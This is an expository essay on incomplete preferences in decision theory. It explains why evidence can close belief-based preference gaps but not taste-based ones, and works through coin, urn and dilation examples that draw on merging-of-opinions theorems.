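# Whether learning closes preference gaps that come from beliefs but not those that come from tastes

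## Two sources of preference gaps, and what updating changes

In decision theory, an agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Preferences are incomplete if neither holds for at least one pair. Textbook models assume completeness. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2020) begins with a remark by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who axiomatized expected utility theory, that it might be more realistic to allow for people who can neither rank two alternatives nor call them equally desirable. Robert Aumann went further in 1962, calling completeness perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory and hard to accept even as a standard for ideal reasoners.

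A preference gap can come from an agent's beliefs or from her tastes. An investor may have no preference between two funds because she cannot say how likely a recession is. A patient may know what each of two treatments would do and still be unable to choose, because she has no settled view of how to weigh length of life against quality of life. Most people would expect more evidence to help the investor eventually but not the patient. Testing that expectation requires a few formal tools, starting with a way to tell a preference gap from indifference.

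### The small-improvement test

Someone who likes tea and coffee equally has no preference between them, and neither does someone who cannot compare two careers. Slightly improving one of the options distinguishes the two cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist and neither career seems better to her. If she were indifferent, a small raise in the lawyer's salary would make her prefer law. Plausibly, she still doesn't prefer law to music, even though law with the raise is better than law without it, so she wasn't indifferent to begin with. A preference gap is a lack of preference that remains after a small improvement to either option.

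The argument predates Raz. R. Duncan Luce published a version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Leonard Savage had hinted at the possibility in 1954.

Some philosophers reject this diagnosis and hold that the two careers do have a ranking, but the chooser doesn't know enough to see it. Others attribute the difficulty to vagueness in the word "better". If the first group is right about a given case, what looks like an unsettled taste is a lack of information, which more knowledge could in principle fix.

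### The unanimity rule

The formal models describe a choice in terms of states, outcomes and options. A state is one way the facts might turn out, and an outcome is what the agent ends up with. An option, or "act", assigns an outcome to every state, so a bet on rain gives one outcome if it rains and another if it stays dry. A standard agent has one probability distribution p over states and one utility function u over outcomes. It ranks an option f by its expected utility, Σₛ p(s)u(f(s)), which weights the utility of the outcome in each state by that state's probability and adds up the results.

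An agent with gaps has a set P of permissible probability distributions, its priors, and a set U of permissible utility functions. It prefers f to g only when f does better under every combination:

f ≻ g if and only if Σₛ p(s)u(f(s)) > Σₛ p(s)u(g(s)) for every p in P and every u in U.

This unanimity rule works like a committee whose members each have one probability distribution and one utility function, and which acts only when no member dissents. In *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences*, Galaabaatar and Karni (2013) derived the general version, with many priors and many utilities, from axioms about preference.

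A preference gap appears when f does better under one combination and g does better under another. Suppose f is ahead by 10 units of utility under the first and behind by 50 under the second. Improving f by 5 everywhere still leaves it behind by 45 under the second, and improving g by 5 instead still leaves f ahead by 5 under the first. Neither change creates a preference, as the small-improvement test requires.

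### Many priors, one utility

If U contains a single utility function, every gap comes from the priors. Truman Bewley proposed this model in 1986 and called it Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where they are not.

*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) describes a politician, Ann, who compares a reform with the status quo. The status quo gives her a certain utility of 0. The reform gives her 30 in state A and −70 in state B, where the states are things like international conditions that become clear only later. Ann regards any probability of A between 0.2 and 0.8 as plausible. If the probability of A is p, the reform's expected utility is 30p − 70(1 − p), or 100p − 70. This rises from −50 at p = 0.2 to +10 at p = 0.8 and crosses zero at p = 0.7, so Ann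 has no preference. If the reform were worth 5 more in both states, the crossing point would drop to 0.65, which is still well inside her range, so she would still have no preference.

In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl designed choice tasks in which certain patterns of choice fit Bewley's model but no model that assumes completeness. Their results provide some evidence that people have preference gaps that come from multiple priors over an ambiguous event, meaning one to which they can attach more than one probability.

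Bewley's model does not let the stakes themselves affect how much evidence closes a preference gap. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, imagines someone who has watched fifteen draws from an urn of black and white balls, nine of them black. She can bet on black, to win $15 or lose $10. If she values money in proportion to its amount, the bet is worth taking whenever the probability of black exceeds 0.4. Multiplying both sums by 100,000 leaves that threshold unchanged, so in Bewley's model she must treat the two bets alike. Hill finds it reasonable to accept the small bet and have no preference about the large one, and builds a model in which higher stakes require more confidence in the relevant beliefs. If Hill is right, the amount of evidence needed to close a gap depends partly on the stakes.

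### One prior, many utilities

The opposite case has a single prior and several utility functions. Aumann first attempted expected utility theory without the completeness axiom in 1962, and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok gave the version with several utilities its modern form in 2004.

Karni and Vierø give a medical example in which one treatment is expected to give 20 more years at 70 percent quality of life and the other 15 years at 90 percent. Treating both forecasts as certain removes the role of beliefs. The patient might still accept two ways of scoring a life. One multiplies years by quality, which gives 14 for the longer life and 13.5 for the healthier one. The other multiplies years by the square of quality, which counts poor health more heavily and gives 9.8 and 12.15. The two scores rank the treatments in opposite orders, and adding a month to either treatment changes neither ranking.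 The patient then has a preference gap even though she knows all the facts about the treatments.

Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, call the two sources indecisiveness in beliefs and indecisiveness in tastes. They identify the first with Bewley's model and derive a model of the second, with one prior and many utilities, from axioms. Both models satisfy continuity and independence (mixing two options with the same third option leaves their ranking unchanged). Ok and colleagues show that preferences meeting these conditions fit one model or the other exactly when they also satisfy a partial form of completeness. *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences* (2019) summarises the result as saying that the agent has either many priors and one utility or one prior and many utilities. An agent who is undecided in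 both beliefs and tastes, as most people facing a hard choice probably are, fits neither model and needs Galaabaatar and Karni's general rule.

### What evidence does to a set of priors

An agent with a single prior learns by Bayes' rule. When it learns that event E has happened, it sets the probability of each state s in E to p(s)/p(E) and the probability of every other state to zero. An agent with a set of priors can use prior-by-prior updating, which applies Bayes' rule separately to each prior in the set and keeps all the results.

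Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, derived this rule from axioms and defended it as suitable for a cautious agent, who would not reject a distribution without being sure that it was wrong. Kovach (2021), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, mentions another point in its favour, a 2008 result by Ghirardato and colleagues: updating every prior is equivalent to consistency over time in the agent's unambiguous preferences, the ones on which all the priors agree. (Pires and Kovach both study agents who rank options by their worst case and therefore have no gaps. The updating rules act on the set of priors, so they carry over.)

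In Kovach's example, Kate asks three experts how likely the economy is to grow, hold steady or shrink. They answer (7/12, 4/12, 1/12), (2/12, 8/12, 2/12) and (1/12, 4/12, 7/12). Then unemployment rises, which in this example rules out growth. Updating each forecast separately puts the probability of a shrinking economy at 1/5 for the first expert, 1/5 for the second and 7/11 for the third. Kate's range for that probability therefore moves up and narrows slightly, from between 0.08 and 0.58 to between 0.20 and 0.64. Both before and after the news, she has no preference about taking an even-money bet that the economy will shrink.

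Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* defines the main rival rule for sets of priors. This rule keeps only the priors that gave the evidence the highest probability and applies Bayes' rule to those. Kate would then follow only the third expert, put the chance of shrinkage at 7/11 and take the bet.

Prior-by-prior updating is the harder test of whether evidence closes gaps, because it never closes a gap merely by dismissing an expert who might still be right.

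### Why updating cannot reach a gap between sure outcomes

Take two options that give the same outcome in every state. Option f always gives x, and option g always gives y. The expected utility of f is

Σₛ p(s)u(x) = u(x) · Σₛ p(s) = u(x),

because probabilities sum to one. In the same way, the expected utility of g is u(y). Under the unanimity rule, then, the agent prefers x to y if and only if u(x) > u(y) for every u in U. The set P has dropped out. Whatever evidence does to P, by either updating rule or by any other, it can neither close a gap between x and y nor open one. The patient with two certain prognoses could read every medical journal in print and be no nearer to a choice.

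The argument also applies to lotteries with known odds. If a treatment has an established 30 percent risk of a side effect, those odds are part of the treatment's description and are the same in every state, so P again makes no difference.

Learning can close the gap when the options are bets. Ann's comparison depends on whether 100p − 70 is positive, which requires p to be above 0.7, and evidence changes p. If news about international conditions moves her range for p from 0.2–0.8 to 0.75–0.9, she prefers the reform, and if it moves the range to 0.3–0.5, she prefers the status quo.

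Karni and Vierø measure incompleteness in beliefs and in tastes separately. For beliefs about an event, they take a bet on the event and find all the lotteries with known odds and the same prizes that the agent cannot rank against it. The measure is the difference between the highest and lowest odds of winning among those lotteries. Under the unanimity rule, it equals the difference between the highest and lowest probability of the event in P, which is 0.6 for Ann and state A. They prove that this measure does not depend on the prizes or on U. For tastes, they take a lottery with known odds and find the range of sure sums that the agent cannot rank against it. This range does not depend on P. Evidence can therefore change the first measure but, as long as U stays fixed, not the second.

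### Two claims, and what they take for granted

The expectation about the investor and the patient thus combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that evidence shrinks belief-based gaps, which exist because the agent's priors differ on which option is better. The second is that evidence does not shrink taste-based gaps, which exist because the agent's utility functions differ on which outcome is better.

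The derivation gives the first claim very little support. It shows that a gap between bets can move, but the gap could move by getting wider. Bayes' rule does not by itself guarantee that the range of probabilities narrows. The priors must also have enough in common for the same evidence to pull them together, as happens with repeated tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown. Even a narrower range may not settle the choice. If Ann's range shrinks to 0.68–0.72, it still straddles 0.7, so she still lacks a preference. Her gap is much smaller in another sense, because any improvement in the reform of more than 2 units is now enough for her to prefer it, whereas at the start it took more than 50.

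Learning can close a taste-based gap between bets without changing anyone's tastes. The second claim looks safer than the first because it is a theorem for sure outcomes, but few real choices are between sure outcomes. Suppose the patient's longer-life treatment works as described only in people with a certain gene variant. In everyone else it gives 13 years at 90 percent quality, which is worse than the other treatment's 15 years at 90 percent. She puts her chance of having the variant at exactly 90 percent. Her two scores still rank the longer-life treatment and the other treatment in opposite orders (13.77 against 13.5 on one score, 9.87 against 12.15 on the other). Because she has a single prior, this gap comes entirely from taste. A genetic test would change what she is choosing between but not her tastes. If it shows that she lacks the variant, both scores favor the other treatment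 and the gap closes. If it shows that she has the variant, she is back to choosing between the two sure outcomes, and no further test can close the gap.

The theorem also assumes that U stays fixed, which may not hold. Papers on updating mostly assume this too. Pires assumes that preferences over lotteries are the same whatever event has happened, and one of Kovach's axioms is that tastes stay the same after information arrives. *Optimal Consumption–Investment Problems under Time-Varying Incomplete Preferences* (2023) treats uncertainty about a market as a lack of knowledge, but imprecise tastes as deep-rooted in the investor. These are reasonable modeling choices, but they are not evidence that real tastes stay fixed while an agent learns. Someone who is still finding out what she likes is an obvious exception.

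The derivation applies only when the description of an outcome includes everything the agent cares about. "A career as a clarinettist" covers many possible lives, so if Raz's chooser doesn't know whether she would enjoy touring, the career is a bet and part of her preference gap comes from her beliefs. The modeller often decides what counts as part of the outcome. For example, the length of time an artificial agent runs can be part of the outcome or a fact that the agent is unsure of.

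The unanimity rule pairs every prior in P with every utility function in U, so dropping a prior never removes a utility function. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, describes a more general model in which particular probabilities are tied to particular utilities. For example, a patient might trust two doctors and treat each one's beliefs and values as a package. One doctor expects the illness to progress slowly and cares most about length of life; the other expects it to progress fast and cares most about quality of life. If a scan shows something the second doctor had thought impossible, Bayes' rule cannot update that doctor's distribution. Even an agent who updates prior by prior then drops that distribution and the emphasis on quality with it, so a fact about the illness closes a preference gap between two sure outcomes.

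Nau cautions that if a prize's value to an agent depends on the state in which she receives it, this affects her choices exactly as a difference in belief would. A woman who turns down a bet on rain may think rain unlikely, or she may have less use for money on wet days. An observer cannot tell which from her choices alone, and anyone who infers her probabilities from her bets assumes that money is worth the same to her in all weather.

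## A coin with an unknown bias: the gap closes

Repeated tosses of a single coin are the most favourable case for the claim that evidence closes belief-based gaps. Suppose an agent can either bet on the next toss, receiving 1 unit of utility for heads and nothing for tails, or take a sure 0.55. The bet's expected utility equals the probability of heads, so she has a preference gap whenever some of her priors put that probability above 0.55 and others put it below.

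Each of her priors is a distribution over the coin's bias, meaning its long-run frequency of heads. The statistician Peter Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model supplies a convenient set of them. Each prior in the set works as though the agent had already seen s tosses, a fraction t of them heads, and the set contains a prior for every t between 0 and 1. (In standard notation these are the Beta(st, s(1 − t)) distributions.) After k heads in n real tosses, Bayes' rule puts the probability of heads on the next toss at (k + st)/(n + s). Updating prior by prior therefore gives a range

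from k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s).

The width of this range is s/(n + s), which depends on the number of tosses but not on how they land. Before the first toss the range runs from 0 to 1, and every toss narrows it.

Take s = 2. After 6 heads in 10 tosses, the range is 0.50 to 0.67. This includes 0.55, so the agent has a preference gap, and raising the sure sum to 0.56 would not settle the choice. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the range is 0.588 to 0.608, and she prefers the bet, although her tastes have not changed and she has not dropped any priors from the set.

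Gaps quickly become rare in this model. At a price of c, the agent has a gap only if k lies strictly between c(n + s) − s and c(n + s). With s = 2, at most two head counts meet this condition. They are 5 and 6 for ten tosses, and 55 and 56 for a hundred. If the coin's true bias is 0.6, the chance of a gap is about one in ten after 100 tosses and about 3 in 10,000 after 1,000.

The gap may close on the wrong preference. If the bias is 0.6, the first hundred tosses have a 13 percent chance of producing 54 heads or fewer. The agent then prefers the sure 0.55 to a bet that is really worth 0.6.

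### When the price equals the bias

If the sure sum happens to equal the coin's true bias p, the gap never closes for good. As before, no more than two head counts leave a gap, but now they sit in the middle of the likely counts. The likely counts spread out in proportion to √n, so the probability of a gap at toss n is roughly

s / √(2πnp(1 − p)).

For p = 0.55 and s = 2, this probability is about 16 percent after 100 tosses and 1.6 percent after 10,000. It falls so slowly that the agent can expect gaps at about 320 of the first 10,000 tosses and about 3,200 of the first million. With probability one, the gaps recur forever, because the number of heads minus its expected value is a random walk that keeps returning to near zero. Between gaps she sometimes prefers the bet and sometimes the sure sum.

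These later gaps matter very little. After n tosses, changing the sure sum by more than 2/(n + 2) is enough to make all the priors lead to the same choice, and by toss 10,000 that threshold is 0.0002. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from an online course in quantitative economics, works out the rates. For two Beta priors with equal s, the probabilities of heads differ by an amount of order 1/n. This difference shrinks faster than the error they share, because the observed frequency k/n varies around the true bias by an amount of order 1/√n.

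### Why two priors come to agree

The coin example depends on a particular family of priors. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result in 1962, now known as the merging of opinions. It measures disagreement by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event:

d(P, Q) = sup over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

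The distance is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when some event has probability one under P and zero under Q.

The theorem's main condition is that Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. If this holds and we update both priors on the same growing stream of data, the distance between their predictions about the whole future goes to zero with probability one under Q. If the condition also holds in the other direction, the priors are mutually absolutely continuous and each gives probability one to their predictions merging.

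The proof tracks the probability that Q gave to the data so far, divided by the probability that P gave to the same data. Under P, the expected value of this ratio after the next observation equals its present value, and a non-negative quantity with that property must converge. Absolute continuity keeps the ratio from growing without bound on data drawn from Q. Once the ratio stops changing, new data no longer favor one prior over the other, so the two priors give the same predictions.

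QuantEcon illustrates the theorem with a sceptic, who starts with a probability of heads of 0.11, and an optimist, who starts with 0.89. After 600 simulated tosses of a coin with bias 0.65, their probabilities for the next toss differ by only about 0.01, but the total variation distance between their beliefs is still 0.23. The distance is larger because it covers every event, including those about the coin's long-run frequency. An agent who held both priors could have a clear preference about a bet on the next toss but still have a preference gap about a bet on the bias.

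Blackwell and Dubins's theorem guarantees merging only "with probability one", so it doesn't cover events of probability zero. As QuantEcon points out, this means it does not apply to a coin whose bias is exactly 0.65, because the sceptic and the optimist both spread their probability smoothly over all possible biases and so give that exact value probability zero. Their beliefs do merge, but showing this requires a different result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem.

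### From two priors to a whole set

An agent with a preference gap may have infinitely many priors. Even if each pair of priors eventually agrees, some pair could still be far apart at every date. *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, by Stewart and Nielsen, sets out a 1990 theorem by Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld that rules this out for certain sets of priors. The set must be closed and convex (it contains every weighted average of its members), with finitely many extreme points (members that are not averages of other members). Its members must also be mutually absolutely continuous. Under these conditions, the largest distance between any two members almost surely goes to zero.

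Updating an average of the corners gives an average of the updated corners, with different weights, and no two such averages can be further apart than the two most distant updated corners. There are only finitely many pairs of corners, and each pair merges by Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, so the whole set merges at least as fast as the slowest pair. This result would cover, for example, three experts' forecasts together with all their weighted averages, as long as no expert rules out something that another considers possible.

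The 1990 conditions are hard to weaken much without losing the guarantee of uniform merging. Schervish and Seidenfeld showed that compactness, a weaker condition on the set, does not guarantee it. But Walley's set has infinitely many corners and isn't closed, and its range for the next toss still shrinks to a point. So the 1990 conditions are sufficient for a gap to close, but not necessary.

The gap can also close when the evidence is uncertain. Stewart and Nielsen extend the theorem to Jeffrey conditioning, which generalizes Bayes' rule to experiences that make an event more probable but not certain. This requires extra assumptions, including that an agent's current probabilities equal her expected future probabilities. Under those assumptions, an agent whose probabilities for an event ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 could settle on, say, 0.8. She would still be uncertain about the event, but the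 evidence would have removed her ambiguity, which is enough to close a belief-based gap.

### Agreement without the truth

All this concerns agreement between priors, which can agree and still be wrong. Massimo Marinacci showed in 2002 that repeated draws, with replacement, from a single urn of unknown composition lead priors to agree on the true composition if each gives it positive probability. Every updated prior then concentrates on that composition, and ambiguity fades away.

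In *Learning from ambiguous and misspecified models*, Marinacci and Massari (2019) drop the assumption that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. They consider finitely many hypotheses and a compact set of priors, each of which gives every hypothesis some weight. Ambiguity fades if one hypothesis eventually fits the data overwhelmingly better than all the others, even if it is false.

In the main example, an agent believes that an urn contains either one-third or two-thirds white balls. One of her priors treats the two hypotheses as equally likely, and the other gives the two-thirds hypothesis a probability of 3/4. Her probability of drawing white therefore ranges from 0.5 to 0.583, and she has a preference gap between a bet on white and a sure 0.55. Each white ball drawn doubles the odds in favor of two-thirds, and each red ball halves them. If the true share of white is 3/5, a typical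 hundred draws contain 20 more white balls than red, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Under both priors, she becomes nearly certain of the two-thirds hypothesis, so the gap closes even though that hypothesis is false.

In that case the error does no harm at a price of 0.55, because the bet is worth 0.6. But if the true share were 0.52, both priors would still converge on two-thirds, the better of the two available hypotheses. The agent's gap would close, but she would end up permanently preferring a bet worth 0.52 to a sure 0.55.

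Ambiguity does not fade if the true share is exactly one half, because the data then favor neither hypothesis. The number of white balls minus the number of red ones keeps returning to zero, and each time it does, the agent's range returns to its starting values, 0.5 to 0.583. In the coin example, by contrast, the recurring gap gets smaller each time. These returns to zero become rarer over time. At most late dates one color is well ahead and the two priors give nearly the same probability, which is close to one-third at some of those dates and two-thirds at others.

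Such ties require a coincidence when there are finitely many hypotheses and the draws are independent, so ambiguity seems to fade in the normal case. But Marinacci and Massari are cautious about applying this to the real world. They give the example of the stock market, which has several competing models of returns, a great deal of data and no test that clearly favors one model. An investor with several priors over those models could keep her preference gap for a very long time.

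### Priors that rule out too much

The theorems about merging all limit which possibilities one prior can rule out when another does not. Two priors violate this limit completely if one assigns probability 1 to a bias of 0.30 and the other assigns probability 1 to a bias of 0.75. No sequence of tosses changes either prior, so an agent who holds both will always have a gap at 0.55.

In a partial violation, one prior might spread its probability evenly over all biases from 0 to 1, while the other spreads it evenly from 0 to ½ and rules out anything higher. Before any tosses, the two probabilities of heads are 0.5 and 0.25, so the agent prefers a sure 0.55 to the bet. If the true bias is below ½, the two probabilities merge as she sees more tosses. If the true bias is 0.8, the first approaches 0.8 and the second approaches 0.5, the closest it can get. She then has a gap that she didn't have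 before the tosses, and further tosses never remove it.

Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, prove that such cases have no middle ground. Any prior P can be split into two parts relative to another prior Q:

P = δPᵃ + (1 − δ)Pˢ.

Here Pᵃ is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, and Pˢ gives probability one to some event that has probability zero under Q. Assume that the evidence is shared, accumulates, and eventually settles every question at issue. Sharing requires Q to give positive probability to every finite body of evidence that has positive probability under P. Then P gives probability δ to merging with Q and probability 1 − δ to polarization, in which the total variation distance goes to 1. P gives probability zero to the distance settling at 0.6 or oscillating forever.

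Of the two priors above, the wider one puts half its probability on biases that the narrower one rules out, so δ is ½. The wider prior gives merging and polarization a probability of ½ each. The narrower prior gives merging a probability of one, because it puts no weight on the biases that would prevent it.

Nielsen and Stewart also argue that rationality does not require absolute continuity. Absolute continuity is a relation between priors, and they see no principled way to choose which prior the others should be absolutely continuous with respect to. In problems with uncountably many possibilities, some possible events must get probability zero anyway. Their argument is a strong objection to using the merging theorem to show that all rational people will eventually agree. It has less force against the claim that one agent's gap about a coin will close, since she can satisfy the condition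 by using only priors that spread some probability over every bias. The law also shows that a small violation of the condition has a small effect. If P differs from an absolutely continuous prior only by putting a millionth of its weight on something that Q rules out, P gives polarization a probability of one in a million.

When Bayesian agents disagree about many issues at once, some public signals can persistently drive them towards opposite extremes on every issue they disagree about. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) characterizes these signals.

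### Why the theorems give no date

A theorem about a limit says what happens eventually, and "eventually" can be as late as one likes. In Walley's model, suppose that heads come up a fraction p of the time, with p above the price c. The gap closes once k/(n + s) reaches c, which takes

n = sc/(p − c)

tosses. With p = 0.6 and c = 0.55 this is 11s, or 22 tosses if s is 2 and 2,200 tosses if s is 200. Two priors from the second set are as mutually absolutely continuous as two from the first. Whatever date someone names, there are priors that satisfy Blackwell and Dubins's condition and still leave a gap on that date. (If the agent put no upper limit on s, her range would never narrow at all.)

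The formula also contains p, which the agent doesn't know. If she knew how far the bias was from the price, she would have no gap to close. So even if she knows her own s, she cannot work out in advance how many tosses she will need.

The rate at which the gap closes can be calculated for particular models. For the sceptic and the optimist tossing a coin with bias 0.65, QuantEcon calculates an average distance of 0.52 after 100 tosses, 0.18 after 1,000 and 0.06 after 10,000. These figures depend on the coin's bias. In a simulation that drew 80 biases from the sceptic's prior, the distance had fallen below 0.30 for 14 percent of the coins after 500 tosses and for 68 percent after 2,000. The distance shrank most slowly for coins with biases below 0.004, which the optimist had considered so improbable that she needed a very large number of tails to be persuaded.

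Stewart and Nielsen note in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities* that approximate consensus may arrive only in the very long run, and that the probabilities in a set can first move further apart, whatever the evidence turns out to be.

### People who keep seeing draws from one urn

The theorems describe ideal Bayesian agents, but Nicholls, Romm and Zimper (2015), in *The impact of statistical learning on violations of the sure-thing principle*, looked for a similar effect in people. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, if two bets pay the same amount in some event, the size of that amount should not affect the choice between them. Daniel Ellsberg described the classic violation in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The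 second pair of bets is the first pair with a prize for yellow added to both. The usual explanation is that people avoid bets whose odds they don't know.

In the experiment, subjects bet repeatedly on draws from an urn with unknown proportions of colored balls. One group saw the ball drawn after each bet. The other did not, and could learn only by thinking about the problem. Violations did not fall more in the group that saw the draws, as they should have if draws reduce ambiguity and ambiguity causes the violations.

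This is limited evidence about preference gaps, because the subjects had to place a bet each time, so the experiment recorded their choices but not whether they had a preference. The violations may also have had a cause other than ambiguity. A working paper with the same title notes that prospect theory, which describes people as weighting probabilities unevenly, allows similar violations even when the odds are known. If that explains the violations, the subjects could have learned the urn's exact composition and still chosen as before.

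Zimper also co-wrote *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and nonvanishing ambiguity*, which instead assumes that the ambiguity really did persist. The agent in this model tests her priors against the data and updates only those that pass. A prior passes if its expected log-likelihood (the average, over the hypotheses it covers, of how well each fits the data) is close enough to that of the best prior in the set. A "stubbornness" parameter γ ≥ 1 sets how close it must be. The larger γ is, the more priors pass and the more ambiguity is left in the limit, as the 2016 working-paper version explains.

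Suppose each of the agent's priors assigns probability 1 to a single bias, and the coin really lands heads 60 percent of the time. Log-likelihoods are negative, so a prior passes if its log-likelihood is at least γ times the highest one. With γ = 1, only the prior on 0.6 passes in the long run. With γ = 1.05, every prior on a bias between about 0.47 and 0.72 continues to pass however many times she tosses the coin, so her gap at 0.55 is permanent.

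This result depends on the dogmatic priors. If every prior gave the true bias positive weight, all the survivors would converge on it whatever the value of γ. The model therefore explains lasting ambiguity by dropping the condition that made ambiguity fade in Marinacci's urn.

Such an agent would be hard to tell from a slow learner in a short experiment. If the slow learner follows Walley's model with s = 20, then after 60 heads in 100 tosses her range is 0.50 to 0.67 and the stubborn agent's is 0.47 to 0.72, so both have a gap at 0.55. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the slow learner's range has narrowed to 0.588 to 0.608 and she takes the bet, while the stubborn agent's range is still 0.47 to 0.72.

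## A fair coin toss that opens a gap

Repeated tosses of one coin narrow an agent's range of probabilities when her priors have enough in common. But a single toss can widen the range whichever way the coin lands. Seidenfeld and Wasserman gave the first systematic account of this effect, which they call dilation, in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (1993).

In the standard example, an agent knows very little about the event G that a sealed envelope contains a red card. One of her two priors gives G a probability of 0.1 and the other gives it 0.9. Someone is about to toss a fair coin, and the toss is independent of the envelope under both priors. Let A be the event that either the card is red and the coin lands heads, or the card is not red and the coin lands tails. The first prior gives A a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5. The second gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5, which is also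 0.5.

The agent can either bet on A, receiving 1 unit of utility if it happens and nothing otherwise, or take a sure 0.4. Before the toss she prefers the bet, because its expected utility is 0.5 under both priors. If the coin lands heads, A happens only if the card is red, which has probability 0.1 under one prior and 0.9 under the other. She then has a preference gap, and raising the sure amount to 0.41 would not close it. If the coin lands tails, A happens only if the card is not red, so the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and she has a gap again. She therefore knows before the toss that she will lose her preference for the bet when she sees the result.

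Under each prior, the probability of A before the toss is the average of its two possible values after it, as Bayes' rule requires, so if it falls after heads, it rises after tails. The two priors gave A the same probability at the start only because uncertainty about the coin cancelled out their difference over the envelope. Once the agent sees the coin, that uncertainty is gone and the two probabilities for A differ.

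### When a range widens whatever the result

Write low(A) and high(A) for the lowest and highest probabilities that the agent's priors give to A (strictly, the infimum and supremum). An experiment dilates A if every possible result E satisfies

low(A | E) < low(A) ≤ high(A) < high(A | E).

In the example, the low and high ends of the range both start at 0.5, then move to 0.1 and 0.9. Dilation can never happen for an agent with a single prior, because her low and high values are always equal.

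Dilation requires the priors to disagree about how A correlates with a result E. The ratio p(A and E) / (p(A)p(E)) is above 1 if A and E are positively correlated under a prior, below 1 if they are negatively correlated, and 1 if they are independent. For A and heads, it is 0.2 under the first prior and 1.8 under the second. Seidenfeld and Wasserman proved that whenever dilation occurs, the following holds for every result E: A and E must be negatively correlated under any prior that gives A its lowest probability after E, and positively correlated under any prior that gives A its highest probability after E.

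They also proved a sufficient condition on the priors before the experiment. Dilation is certain if, for every E, A and E are negatively correlated under some prior that gives A its lowest initial probability and positively correlated under some prior that gives A its highest. The envelope example meets this condition because both priors initially give A a probability of 0.5. If the set of priors is closed and convex, dilation also requires the set to contain a prior under which A and E are independent. In the example, that prior is the equal mixture of the two, which gives the red card a probability of 0.5.

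Some cases meet the necessary conditions but not the sufficient one. Pedersen and Wheeler's *Demystifying Dilation* proposed a single condition as both necessary and sufficient. It applies the correlation test to every prior that reaches or comes close to the lowest or highest probability after E. Nielsen and Stewart's *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation* (2021) showed that this condition is not sufficient. In their example, one prior gives A a probability of 0.625, which falls to 0.27 after a certain result, while the other starts at 0.25 and rises to 0.83. The correlations have the required signs, but the lowest probability rises from 0.25 to 0.27, so A does not dilate. The error does not affect Seidenfeld and Wasserman's theorems.

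Pedersen and Wheeler (2019), in *Dilation and Asymmetric Relevance*, accepted the counterexample and repaired the condition by comparing each prior's probability after E with the lowest and highest initial values in the set, rather than with that prior's own initial value. This works, but it makes the condition close to a restatement of the definition. They also noticed that learning whether A happened dilates the event that had failed to dilate A, so dilation, unlike correlation, isn't symmetric.

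### Paying not to look

For an agent with one prior, free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. I. J. Good defended this principle in a well-known 1967 article. Leonard Savage had already proved a version of it, and Frank Ramsey had the idea earlier still, in unpublished work. If a ranges over the options and e over the possible results, then

Σₑ p(e) maxₐ E[u(a) | e] ≥ maxₐ Σₑ p(e) E[u(a) | e].

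The left side is the expected value of looking first and choosing the best option given the result, and the right side is the value of choosing now. Looking cannot do worse, because an agent who looks can still make the choice she would have made without looking. It does strictly better unless some option is best after every result.

Someone who held only one of the two priors would obey this principle and put a high value on seeing the coin. With only the first prior, they would take the sure 0.4 after heads, when the bet is worth 0.1, and would bet after tails, when it is worth 0.9. That plan has an expected value of 0.65, compared with 0.5 for betting without looking. With only the second prior, they would also gain 0.15 from looking, but they would bet after heads and take the sure 0.4 after tails.

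| Plan | Value under first prior | Value under second prior |
|---|---|---|
| Bet without looking | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Look, then bet only after tails | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Look, then bet only after heads | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Look, then bet after either result | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Look, then take 0.4 after either result | 0.40 | 0.40 |

An agent who has both priors cannot rank either of the plans worth 0.65 against betting without looking. Under both priors, the last plan is worse than betting without looking, but her preferences after the toss still permit her to carry it out. If she expects to take the sure sum whenever she has a gap, she should be willing to pay up to 0.1 to avoid seeing the coin. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld call such a payment negative tuition.

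Some decision rules make this loss unavoidable. In *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*, Pedersen and Wheeler consider an agent who follows Γ-maximin, which means she always picks the option with the best worst-case expected utility. She can bet on A, winning or losing $1, or accept a sure loss of 50 cents. Before a fair coin is tossed, the bet is worth zero, so she takes it. After she learns the result, whether heads or tails, the bet's worst-case expected value is −$0.80, so she accepts the sure loss. She would therefore pay up to 50 cents to avoid learning how the coin landed.

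A more permissive rule, E-admissibility, allows any option that is best under at least one prior. It permits the agent to refuse the information but never requires her to. Pedersen and Wheeler add that if she breaks ties by using the least informative distribution available, she will follow Good's principle. Seidenfeld responds to the Γ-maximin case by giving up the decision rule and keeping the set of priors.

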